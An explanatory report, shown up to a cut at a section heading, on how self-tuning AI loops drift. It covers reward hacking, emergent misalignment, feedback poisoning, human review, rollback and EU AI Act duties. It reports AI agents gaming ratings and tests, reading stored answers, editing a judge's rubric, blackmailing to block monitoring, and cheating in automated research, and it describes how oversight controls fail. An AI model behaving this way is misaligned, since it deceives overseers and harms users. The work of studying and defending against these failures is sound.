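Loops that change only text can have the same problem. A language model uses the text in its prompt as evidence about how to act, so a record of past answers and their ratings can change its behaviour much as training would. In-context reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in a score through feedback in the prompt or memory, without changing the model's weights. An instruction learned this way and saved in a shared prompt affects every later request that uses the prompt.

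*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the invented retailer's. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B stored its conversations with simulated customers, along with their ratings, and consulted them when new requests came in. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, then much worse by round 60. The logs showed that between those tests the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The size of the change is uncertain because each test had only ten requests, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

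In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings that made a harmful shortcut look successful. In one, a medical assistant reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases on average, and none did so without the histories. This is good evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. The test doesn't measure how often such histories would form in a real product, because the researchers wrote them to produce the effect.

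Memory can also weaken safety behaviour unrelated to ratings. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, summarise useful strategies from three rounds of repairing software. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced such code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%. The strategies came from ordinary repair work, so a reviewer looking for harmful instructions might have found nothing to remove. It would be useful to know whether any long text about coding has the same effect.

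The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself. Refusals rose to 66.9%, and harmful code fell to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading histories, a similar instruction cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such a warning takes very little effort to add, but it restored only part of the lost safety in both tests.

A change in the order of steps can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used an optimiser to improve how a system solved ordinary programming problems. The best design generated three answers and had a model combine or choose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the design looked harmless. The final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one.

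Some of this rise follows from making three attempts. If each had a 54.4% chance of producing harmful code and the attempts were independent, at least one would do so

1 − (1 − 0.544)³ = 90.5%

of the time. The observed 83.1% is a little lower, as one would expect if attempts at the same request tend to agree. Nobody had scored safety during the search, so the optimiser had no reason to avoid this design. Telling the final step to consider safety brought harmful results down only to 77.5%.

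Shao and colleagues also tested agents that build tools and reuse them. Across eight models, 65.5% of the tests ended in unsafe behaviour, because either the tool or the way the agent used it was insecure. This is weaker evidence that the loop caused harm, because there was no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code for each task, which might have been just as insecure. Agents that took in outside software were also poor at noticing hidden malicious code. The best agent refused only 7.3% of the infected projects, but 69.0% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

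#### Good habits in the wrong place

A system can learn behaviour that is right for the requests it was tuned on but wrong for others. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave models maths problems and let them choose between reasoning directly, which lost 0.2 points, and using a coding tool, which lost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

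The models solved easy problems, with the results added to their prompts, and then took a test of hard ones. One version of Qwen3-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded tool use. After five rounds of easy problems, the share of hard problems on which it used the tool fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without this training fell from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the training had made the model more accurate at first but less accurate by the end. The exact gap is uncertain because accuracy moved up and down between rounds.

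The retailer's assistant could learn from thousands of simple returns that checking the order record rarely changes the answer, so it might skip the check. That would save time on simple requests but cause errors on complicated ones. The average score might still rise because simple requests are so common.

In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and all could see the results of earlier rounds. Training against collusion reduced it at first. When collusion needed only two or four participants to succeed, early successes led more agents to join in, and the rate rose again. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged it, often to near zero. Han and colleagues set the rewards, so the experiment shows how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its record of past results, but not that agents in ordinary products tend to collude.

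#### Optimisers in use

The most direct evidence about prompt optimisers comes from working systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic tuning for contract analysis, compliance checks and code review. In an early prototype, an optimiser was tuning a judge to match reference ratings of code on a five-point scale. It replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing ratings that the software could read. The software then entered a default rating of 3 each time. These defaults happened to be closer to the references than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder.

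In another case, agents with a true success rate of 68% passed every test because they had found the stored answers. Elsewhere, a wrong label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. One new prompt used vocabulary that a judge preferred, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at finding defects.

In each of these cases, the loop counted an error in its evaluation as progress. Not all of them are in-context reward hacking, however. The wrong label, for instance, gave the optimiser a wrong target.

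Wahi recommends letting fixed software checks overrule a model's approval. A check that rejects unreadable output would have stopped the empty rubric. Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach prevents it from copying them, and a test it can't pass honestly reveals whether it has found them anyway. These measures make sense, but the evidence comes from one engineer's report on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and no parallel loop was run without the checks for comparison. The measures also can't detect a bad answer in the right format.

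Even an optimiser that raises true quality can introduce a new fault. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the optimised prompt made the agent put its answer first. This usually helped, but the agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had expressed doubt under the original prompt. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an assistant that tells a customer she can't have a refund when it should have asked a colleague. Scoring confident mistakes separately from uncertain answers would reveal the change.

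### Does one bad habit spread?

Learning to cheat on one task can make a model behave worse on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported it in 2025 in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced it in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, which is much larger than the main model Williams and colleagues used.

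Jose and Stastny changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that they required wrong answers. The model could pass only by cheating, for example by stopping the program before the tests ran, and its prompt contained hints about how to do this. After brief reinforcement learning, it cheated almost every time. The researchers then put it in unrelated situations. In one, it could blackmail someone to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

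One remedy tested in this experiment, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with misbehaviour. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, so an operator can't assume that the method will work on another model.

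Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even when an opponent argued against it. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than a model without this preparation, the opposite of what developers would have expected if their loop checked the model's values by asking about them. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, the four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

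These experiments are an extreme case because an honest model could not have passed the tests. In most products an honest answer can earn a good score, and a mild habit such as Composer's needless questions may not lead to other bad behaviour. But real training data does contain faulty tests, so an operator that catches a model cheating should check whether its behaviour has changed in other ways too.

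There is some evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread between coding and conversation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and that training it towards sycophancy raised its code-gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. But this model was meant to find exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studied simple and obvious cheating on coding tasks, leaves open whether such behaviour spreads beyond code.

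Detectors trained on one unwanted behaviour vary in how well they recognise others. In the auditing experiments, a detector trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising answers that were long just to score well, and vice versa. Detection across code gaming and either of these behaviours was much closer to guessing. An operator therefore can't rely on a sycophancy detector to find code gaming.

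A retrained model can also become less safe without any cheating. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on coding problems they had generated themselves. All of the models became less safe, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions against misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it, much as Williams and colleagues' model behaved well until it interacted with a vulnerable user.

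### Feedback from people who want to steer the model

Outsiders can also influence a loop that learns from users by deliberately feeding it misleading data, which is called poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user, with no access beyond prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes in the answers that a feedback-trained model gave to everyone. The changes went beyond tone and included false factual claims and less secure code.

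A small amount of feedback can be enough because it may be most of what the loop receives on a subject. Suppose the retailer's customers rate one answer in twenty, or 5,000 a day. If 100 daily requests concern mattress returns, the retailer gets about five ratings a day on them. Someone who submits ten more increases the total by only 0.2% but supplies two-thirds of the ratings on that subject. A check for unusual changes in the overall average would almost certainly miss this. To detect it, the retailer would have to count ratings by subject and by account.

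Prompt optimisers are vulnerable too. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) reports that they resisted simple manipulation of the requests fairly well but were much more vulnerable to manipulation of the feedback. An operator that screens customers' messages but not their ratings is therefore still exposed to the more dangerous kind of manipulation. Optimisers were sometimes safer when the score included safety than when it ignored it. The proposed defences reduced the effect of false feedback but did not fully prevent it.

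The retailer could limit how many ratings from each account count towards any one subject. This would stop one persistent customer from outvoting everyone else, but would do less against a coordinated group. The retailer could also use ratings only to choose which traces to relabel, and let its own staff decide the correct answer. A false complaint would then waste a few minutes of someone's time but wouldn't become a reward. However, the retailer would have to pay for labels again.

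## What is lost when nobody reviews the changes?

Having staff decide every correct answer is expensive, and a loop can run with much less of their time. An operator can divide the decisions between people and software in four ways:

| Arrangement | What people decide | What the software does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | Whether each new version goes live | Finds faults, proposes changes and tests them |
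| Approve exceptions | Only what a rule marks as risky or uncertain | Releases everything else |
| Set goals and limits | What counts as success, and what the system may never do | Proposes, tests and releases |
| Nobody decides | Nothing once the loop is running | Also writes or changes the criteria for success |

Pydantic's monitoring product, Logfire, requires approval of every change. According to Pydantic's *Your traces already know how to fix your prompt*, its optimiser reads up to a hundred recent conversations, gives failures the most weight, and proposes at most one edit to reduce errors and one to improve quality. Each claim behind an edit has to cite traces that the developer can open. If a broken tool or an exhausted quota caused the failures, the optimiser reports that instead of changing the prompt. Pydantic's *Prompt optimization from production runs* adds that developers can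 start without offline evaluation, in which case the reviewer is the only check before release. Google's tool also proposes changes and leaves approval to the developer, according to Melnyk and Dai (2026) in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*.

*Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a loop with human review at two points. A schedule or an alert starts each cycle, so nobody has to notice a problem first. People then check the labels on the sampled traces, and an engineer reviews the optimiser's proposed change. The new version can replace the old one only if it passes a held-out set of tests. The optimiser was still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), and Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview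 (preview)* (2026) advises against using it for production workloads.

TensorZero's Autopilot is meant for operators who want to set only goals and limits. Mehta and Bianconi, in *We're building an automated AI engineer, and it works*, expect engineers to define the behaviour they want, decide how to measure it and select good feedback. The software analyses the logs, tries prompts and models, sets up A/B tests and writes some of the judges. If nobody reads those judges, or if the engineer who chose the goal leaves and the loop keeps running, the operator has a "nobody decides" arrangement without having chosen it.

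### Review as part of the job

Some operators get regular human review by adding it to work that people already do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support staff labelled more than 5,000 cases while they answered customers. A language model suggested two replies to each message, and the staff member recorded:

- which reply was better, and by how much
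- whether they used it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice

Each person labelled about 11 cases a day and still got through about as much work as colleagues who labelled nothing. Airbnb could now update its models in weeks, where labelling old conversations in separate sessions had taken three months. Models trained on the live labels also did better:

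| Measure | Original | Separate labelling | Live labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Separate labelling had already produced about 40% to 70% of each gain. The comparison also favours live labelling, because the test cases came from the live labels too.

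The record of which replies staff used was valuable. When Airbnb trained a model on the replies that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations became less accurate. When the training data included only preferred replies that staff had also used, both measures improved. Staff may judge a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer than when they are only comparing it with another.

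Airbnb's staff review replies, but they don't review new releases of the models. An automated pipeline retrains, evaluates and redeploys the models. If retraining makes the answers to a rare question worse, staff will find out only when a customer asks it.

At SF Express, auditors decide every appeal over a damaged parcel after seeing the system's recommendation. Zha and colleagues suggest that confident cases could gradually skip this review as accuracy improves, leaving auditors to approve only the exceptions. But in their test of 139 cases, the system got 36 wrong, and skipping review of the high-confidence cases would have let 23 of those errors through. The system was wrong in 24% of the high-confidence cases and 30% of the others, so its confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed a person. The test cases differed from ordinary traffic, so the exact rates may not carry over.

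The undetected errors would also be the more serious kind, wrong approvals. According to a comment in the system's code, staff can reconsider a wrong rejection but can't reverse a wrong approval. In a recent week of cases, the system identified only 34% of the appeals that auditors rejected.

Zha and colleagues also describe confident cases as those where the system and the auditors agree. But if auditors tend to follow the system's recommendation, agreement will rise even when the system is wrong, and less careful review will make human review appear unnecessary sooner.

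### What people add

A person can notice a harm that no score measures, as Airbnb's staff did when they reported missing knowledge. The company deliberately didn't let a language model create those labels. Agreement with reviewers on missing knowledge was 76.5% when staff recorded it during the conversation and 63.9% when they recorded it afterwards, while agreement on the other three labels hardly changed.

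A person can also question the goal. In one of Mehta and Bianconi's tests, Autopilot had to improve a system that finds names of people, places and organisations in news text. Its answers exactly matched the stored labels only 11% of the time. Autopilot found that the labels were noisy and concluded that the best strategy was to imitate their quirks, which raised the match to 78%. This is the right solution if a customer's database depends on those conventions, but if the quirks are annotators' mistakes, the system now repeats them. The score is the same either way, so someone has to read the reasoning Autopilot recorded and ask where the labels came from.

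Approval also makes someone responsible. If the retailer's assistant starts refusing valid claims, the manager who approved the change can explain what she knew and be told to do better. Without an approver, the engineer can blame the score, the person who chose the score can blame the optimiser, and nobody has a strong reason to investigate before release. But the approver needs the power to refuse a change. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway.

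Finally, review can leave a record of why a change was made. Software can produce much of this record, as Logfire does by linking each edit to the traces behind it. That shows why the optimiser proposed an edit, but a person has to write down why the retailer thought the risk was acceptable.

### Approval without understanding

All these benefits depend on careful review. People who work with automated advice may accept it even when their own information contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Zha and colleagues cite earlier research on this bias, including a study of people reading electrocardiograms with a computer's diagnosis, but they didn't measure its effect at SF Express. It is therefore uncertain how strongly the bias affects people who approve new prompts or models.

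A reviewer sees a version that has already won a comparison, and may miss its faults even with great care. Trivia about honey looked harmless in a maths prompt but ruined the model's accuracy, and nobody can tell what a change in weights does by reading it. Human reviewers at Anthropic approved the code that deleted Claude's reasoning.

The score beside a proposal can also mislead reviewers. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) explains that when there are too few conversations to split into separate sets, the company's optimiser may use the same failures to propose a change and to test it. This is noted in the results, but a busy reviewer could easily take "evaluated" to mean "independently tested".

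*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do safety research, some of the work is so hard to check that people and AI systems could both miss the same systematic errors and become wrongly confident in the result. The paper does not test this experimentally, and most refund decisions are much easier to check than safety research. The argument applies more strongly to products that give advice on health or relationships, where even experts may disagree about a good answer.

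The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a change it knows is bad, such as a prompt that omits the longer return period for mattresses, and blocking the change if they approve it. If they reject 12 of 20 such changes, their true detection rate is probably between about 40% and 80%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would reveal a reviewer who approves almost everything.

Speed makes careful review harder. A loop with a five-hour cycle releases

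168 hours / 5 hours ≈ 34 versions a week

and only about eight of these fall within a 40-hour working week. At five minutes each, approving all 34 would take less than three hours. But the comparison suggested earlier for investigating testers' doubts, in which two people read 400 replies in a day, would take 68 person-days a week, or about 14 full-time staff. Even that check reliably detects only a large change.

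The retailer could instead do one such comparison a week, between the current version and the last one that people accepted. This would take two person-days, but a bad version could give up to 700,000 answers before anyone checked it. Delaying a good change also does harm. If a new line in the prompt would prevent 200 wrong refund decisions a day, waiting a week for approval means 1,400 more of them.

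### Tests and automatic rollback

Anchor tests can replace some human review. They are a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, and the operator runs every new version on them. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* recommends comparing each version with such a "gold baseline" before deployment.

The gate should not rely on the average alone. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations* tests an assistant for a fictional lender on 40 questions. More detailed instructions fixed four faults but broke information retrieval elsewhere, and average correctness moved by only 0.024. Averages moved by as much as 0.03 between identical runs, so this change was indistinguishable from noise in the average. In eight cases, the original assistant also reached a correct answer by the wrong route through its tools.

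Snowflake's guide recommends scoring the assistant's route as well as its answer, keeping the same version of the judge, and basing the gate's thresholds on how much identical runs vary. The advice is sound, although the data are synthetic and the guide promotes Snowflake's own product. A full run costs about $12, so testing 34 versions a week would cost roughly $400.

Changes made by people need these tests too. An experienced practitioner at SF Express replaced the system's 62 rules with a simple four-rule decision tree and skipped the usual testing. Accuracy fell to about 67%, lower than that of a model with no rules.

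Once a version is live, software can monitor it and restore the old one automatically. Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* gives typical triggers:

| Problem | Threshold | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower evaluation score | Drop of more than 5% | 4–6 hours |
| Software errors | More than twice the usual rate | 5 minutes |
| Slow responses | 95th-percentile delay above 150% of the target | 10 minutes |
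| Badly formatted output | More than 1% of responses | 15 minutes |

Crashes and delays trigger a rollback within minutes, but a drop in quality takes hours to trigger one. In a five-hour loop, by then the next version, trained on conversations with the faulty one, could already be live. Restoring the old version would not help customers who had already been refused a refund.

A canary release can be too short to help. Pydantic gives the example of a tool that summarises legal documents and gets one in twenty wrong. The developer accepts a better prompt, tries it on a small share of traffic, watches the error rate for five minutes and releases it to everyone. Pydantic mentions 40,000 runs and a prompt nobody has changed in three months. If the runs cover those three months, a canary with 10% of traffic would most likely receive no documents in five minutes. The wrong summaries also don't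 cause software errors, so the developer could watch for a whole day and still miss them.

### Small losses that add up

Each of these checks can pass a long series of slightly worse versions if it compares each one only with its predecessor. Suppose every release loses 0.5% of the previous version's quality. After 30 releases, the share that remains is

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86% of the original quality. With a release every five hours, this takes just over six days.

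| Release | Loss compared with the previous version | Loss compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 14.0% |

Microsoft's 5% threshold would trigger a rollback at the eleventh release if the software compared each release with the original, but would never trigger one if it compared each release with the one before.

The total loss after 30 releases is also much easier to detect than the loss from one release. If the original assistant got 85% of answers right, the retailer would need about 112,000 scored answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from one release, but its assistant produces only 21,000 answers in five hours. To have the same chance of detecting the total loss after 30 releases, it would need about 180 from each version.

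The calculation assumes that every release makes things worse. If gains and losses of 0.5% were equally likely, they would mostly cancel out, and the total change after 30 releases would typically be less than 3% in either direction. A steady decline requires a persistent cause, such as a reward that makes each version a little more flattering than the last. Comparing releases with a fixed baseline will reveal the decline only if the comparison measures the quality that is falling. If the judge scores flattering answers higher, the comparison will show steady improvement instead.

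A baseline needs some maintenance. When the retailer changes its return policy, some of the agreed answers become wrong and staff have to replace them. A person should approve each replacement, because software that could reset the baseline could also erase the evidence of a decline.

### What the optimiser may touch

The same reasoning applies to every other check. In Wahi's report, an optimiser that could edit a judge's rubric replaced it with a placeholder, and the recorded error went down. Melnyk and Dai therefore ensure that whatever proposes a fix at Google never grades it. This prevents direct tampering but doesn't guarantee an independent assessment, since the optimiser and the judge may run on similar models and miss the same errors.

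The retailer could let its optimiser write prompts but deny it write access to the judge, the held-out set, the release thresholds and the logs. It should also enforce important limits in code rather than in the prompt. If the refund tool's code blocks payments above $200 without a staff member's approval, the limit will hold even if the optimiser makes the prompt more generous.

Testing needs its own restrictions. Microsoft warns that its optimiser runs the assistant's real tools when it evaluates candidates, so a test can alter connected systems even if nobody adopts the new version. Suppose the retailer tests each of 50 candidates on the same 200 stored requests, and 30% of the replays end in a refund. Without a separate test system, the retailer would issue 3,000 refunds before anyone saw a proposal. An isolated environment doesn't prevent this if the assistant can still reach the real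 database.

### Where automation does better

People can't read enough outputs to find every fault. Pydantic's summariser fails on one document in twenty, so a developer who reads ten random summaries has a 60% chance of seeing no failures. Automation also saves time. At SF Express, eight rounds of rule-writing took experts about 70 hours, while Zha and colleagues' automatic version took two to three hours and cost $5 to $10. On 139 new cases, the automatic rules scored 80.6% and the experts' rules 77.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. The same model with no rules scored 82.7% on these decisions, though the rules helped it assign the right category.

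Safety problems can also be suitable for automation. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks with minimal human intervention. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August 2026. It also appeared on Anthropic's website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

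Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

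The score combined three to five benchmarks so that it was hard to succeed by improving only one. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. A method failed regardless of its score if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

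For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A retailer that automates its search should therefore use several measures that fail in different ways, instead of one judge.

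Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, they started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

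Cost is a clearer advantage. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

The study also shows how much control an automated search may need. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the unseen benchmark. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper once the results were known. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. The papers gave people a record of the reasons for each method that wasn't influenced by the results, but there were 1,601 of them, far more than most teams would read.

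Even so, monitoring software found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score by luck. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission. Restricting write access doesn't prevent resubmission, because the agent changes nothing it isn't allowed to change. The retailer would have to limit the number of submissions or score each one on new examples. The count of 39 may be too low, since Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about each suspected case and could have missed tricks that another model or a person would recognise.

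In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This training needed only about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to score the result.

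In all these experiments, people chose the faults and the measures before the agents started. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not apply to work that is hard to check, and that an agent has nothing to optimise against when a fault is unknown or too rare for a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict new faults from problems in earlier versions, but haven't yet tested the idea.

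## What does the law ask of systems that keep changing?

Safety regulators usually assess one version of a product before it goes on sale and assume that later units will match it. A tuning loop breaks this assumption. Suppose an assistant for hospital emergency departments reads a nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests one of five levels of urgency, and its maker retunes the prompt every week on recent cases. A year after the assessment, hospitals would be running the 53rd version, and the assessors would have seen only the first.

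Assessing every version in full would make weekly tuning impractical, but without further checks the original assessment would soon be a poor guide to the product in use. The European Union and the United States have adopted similar compromises, in which the maker describes future changes in advance and can then make them without repeating the full assessment.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

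The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include sorting job applications, scoring exams, helping decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*) and triaging emergency patients (Osborne Clarke, *Life Sciences and Healthcare*). Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Osborne Clarke, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk, so a maker couldn't avoid the rules by building triage into a larger records system. AI in medical devices and some other products is high-risk under Annex I if the product needs a third-party safety check.

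The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

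Triage software that is also a medical device falls under both annexes. The amendment requires the software's maker to follow the medical-device assessment procedure but sets no separate date, so the maker would be wise to plan for the earlier of the two annexes' dates.

Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A maker that releases a new prompt every week will find it hard to tell when that has happened. Each edit may be insignificant, but little of the original prompt may remain after a year, and the amendment doesn't specify whether to assess the edits separately or together.

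### What applies to support and coding assistants

The retailer's refund assistant and most coding assistants fall outside the high-risk rules. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since 2 August 2026, and providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Companies must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. None of these duties requires a new assessment when the prompt changes, so the retailer can retune its assistant every day.

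The Act's bans apply to every system, whatever its risk class. One prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the objective or only the effect, so an operator might break the law unintentionally if its tuning loop learned to treat vulnerable users differently, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

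An assistant can also become high-risk if its purpose changes, for example if an insurer's support assistant starts setting prices for health insurance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this rule fits agents poorly. It depends on someone deciding to use the system for a new purpose, but an agent with enough tools may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, has reason to focus on burdens on companies, but this gap could equally let a risky system escape the rules. An optimiser that can add tools makes it more likely that an agent will take on such a task.

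### Oversight and feedback loops

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

For the triage assistant, this means that a nurse can reject any suggestion, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve next week's prompt. Article 17 requires documented procedures for managing modifications, though a maker could try to satisfy that with automatic tests. A nurse checking individual suggestions is a weak substitute for review of the changes. Suppose a new prompt underrates the urgency of one chest-pain patient in fifty, and a nurse sees ten chest-pain patients a week. She will encounter the fault about once every five weeks, and by then the maker will have replaced the prompt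 several times.

If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its maker to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. The triage assistant could easily create a loop if it learned from nurses' decisions, because nurses who see its suggestions may lean towards them, as auditors may at SF Express. The maker could instead tune it only on ratings from doctors who haven't seen the suggestions.

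It is unclear whether a weekly prompt change counts as learning. *Recital 128* on the European Commission's site, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A loop that releases its own prompts fits this description. If an engineer approves each prompt, the maker could argue that these are ordinary updates and that the duty on feedback loops doesn't apply. That would be a poor reading of a rule about bias, because approving a prompt doesn't remove the bias from the data. In any case, Article 15 also requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life.

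### When a change needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

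Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so the triage maker can benefit from planning its changes even if its loop doesn't count as learning. A hospital that makes an unplanned substantial change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the maker's duties.

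CERRE uses a recruitment system to show how hard it is to classify ordinary updates. The employer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different groups. The employer might also use a settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off, which can alter the risks without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE doesn't firmly classify any of these updates, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

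The Act also doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. CERRE notes that makers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define their first assessment. A narrow plan that lists permitted edits suits an optimiser badly, because an optimiser searches for wording that nobody thought of. A broad plan might permit any edit that keeps the test scores above a threshold, including one that improves the scores but leads the assistant to reassure patients who should be worried. A better plan would specify both which parts of the prompt may change and what results each version must achieve.

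The rule's strength also depends on who checks the plan. According to the European Union's amendment, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that involve an outside assessment body. If the triage assistant isn't a medical device, its maker carries out the assessment and so judges its own plan.

### Change control plans in the United States

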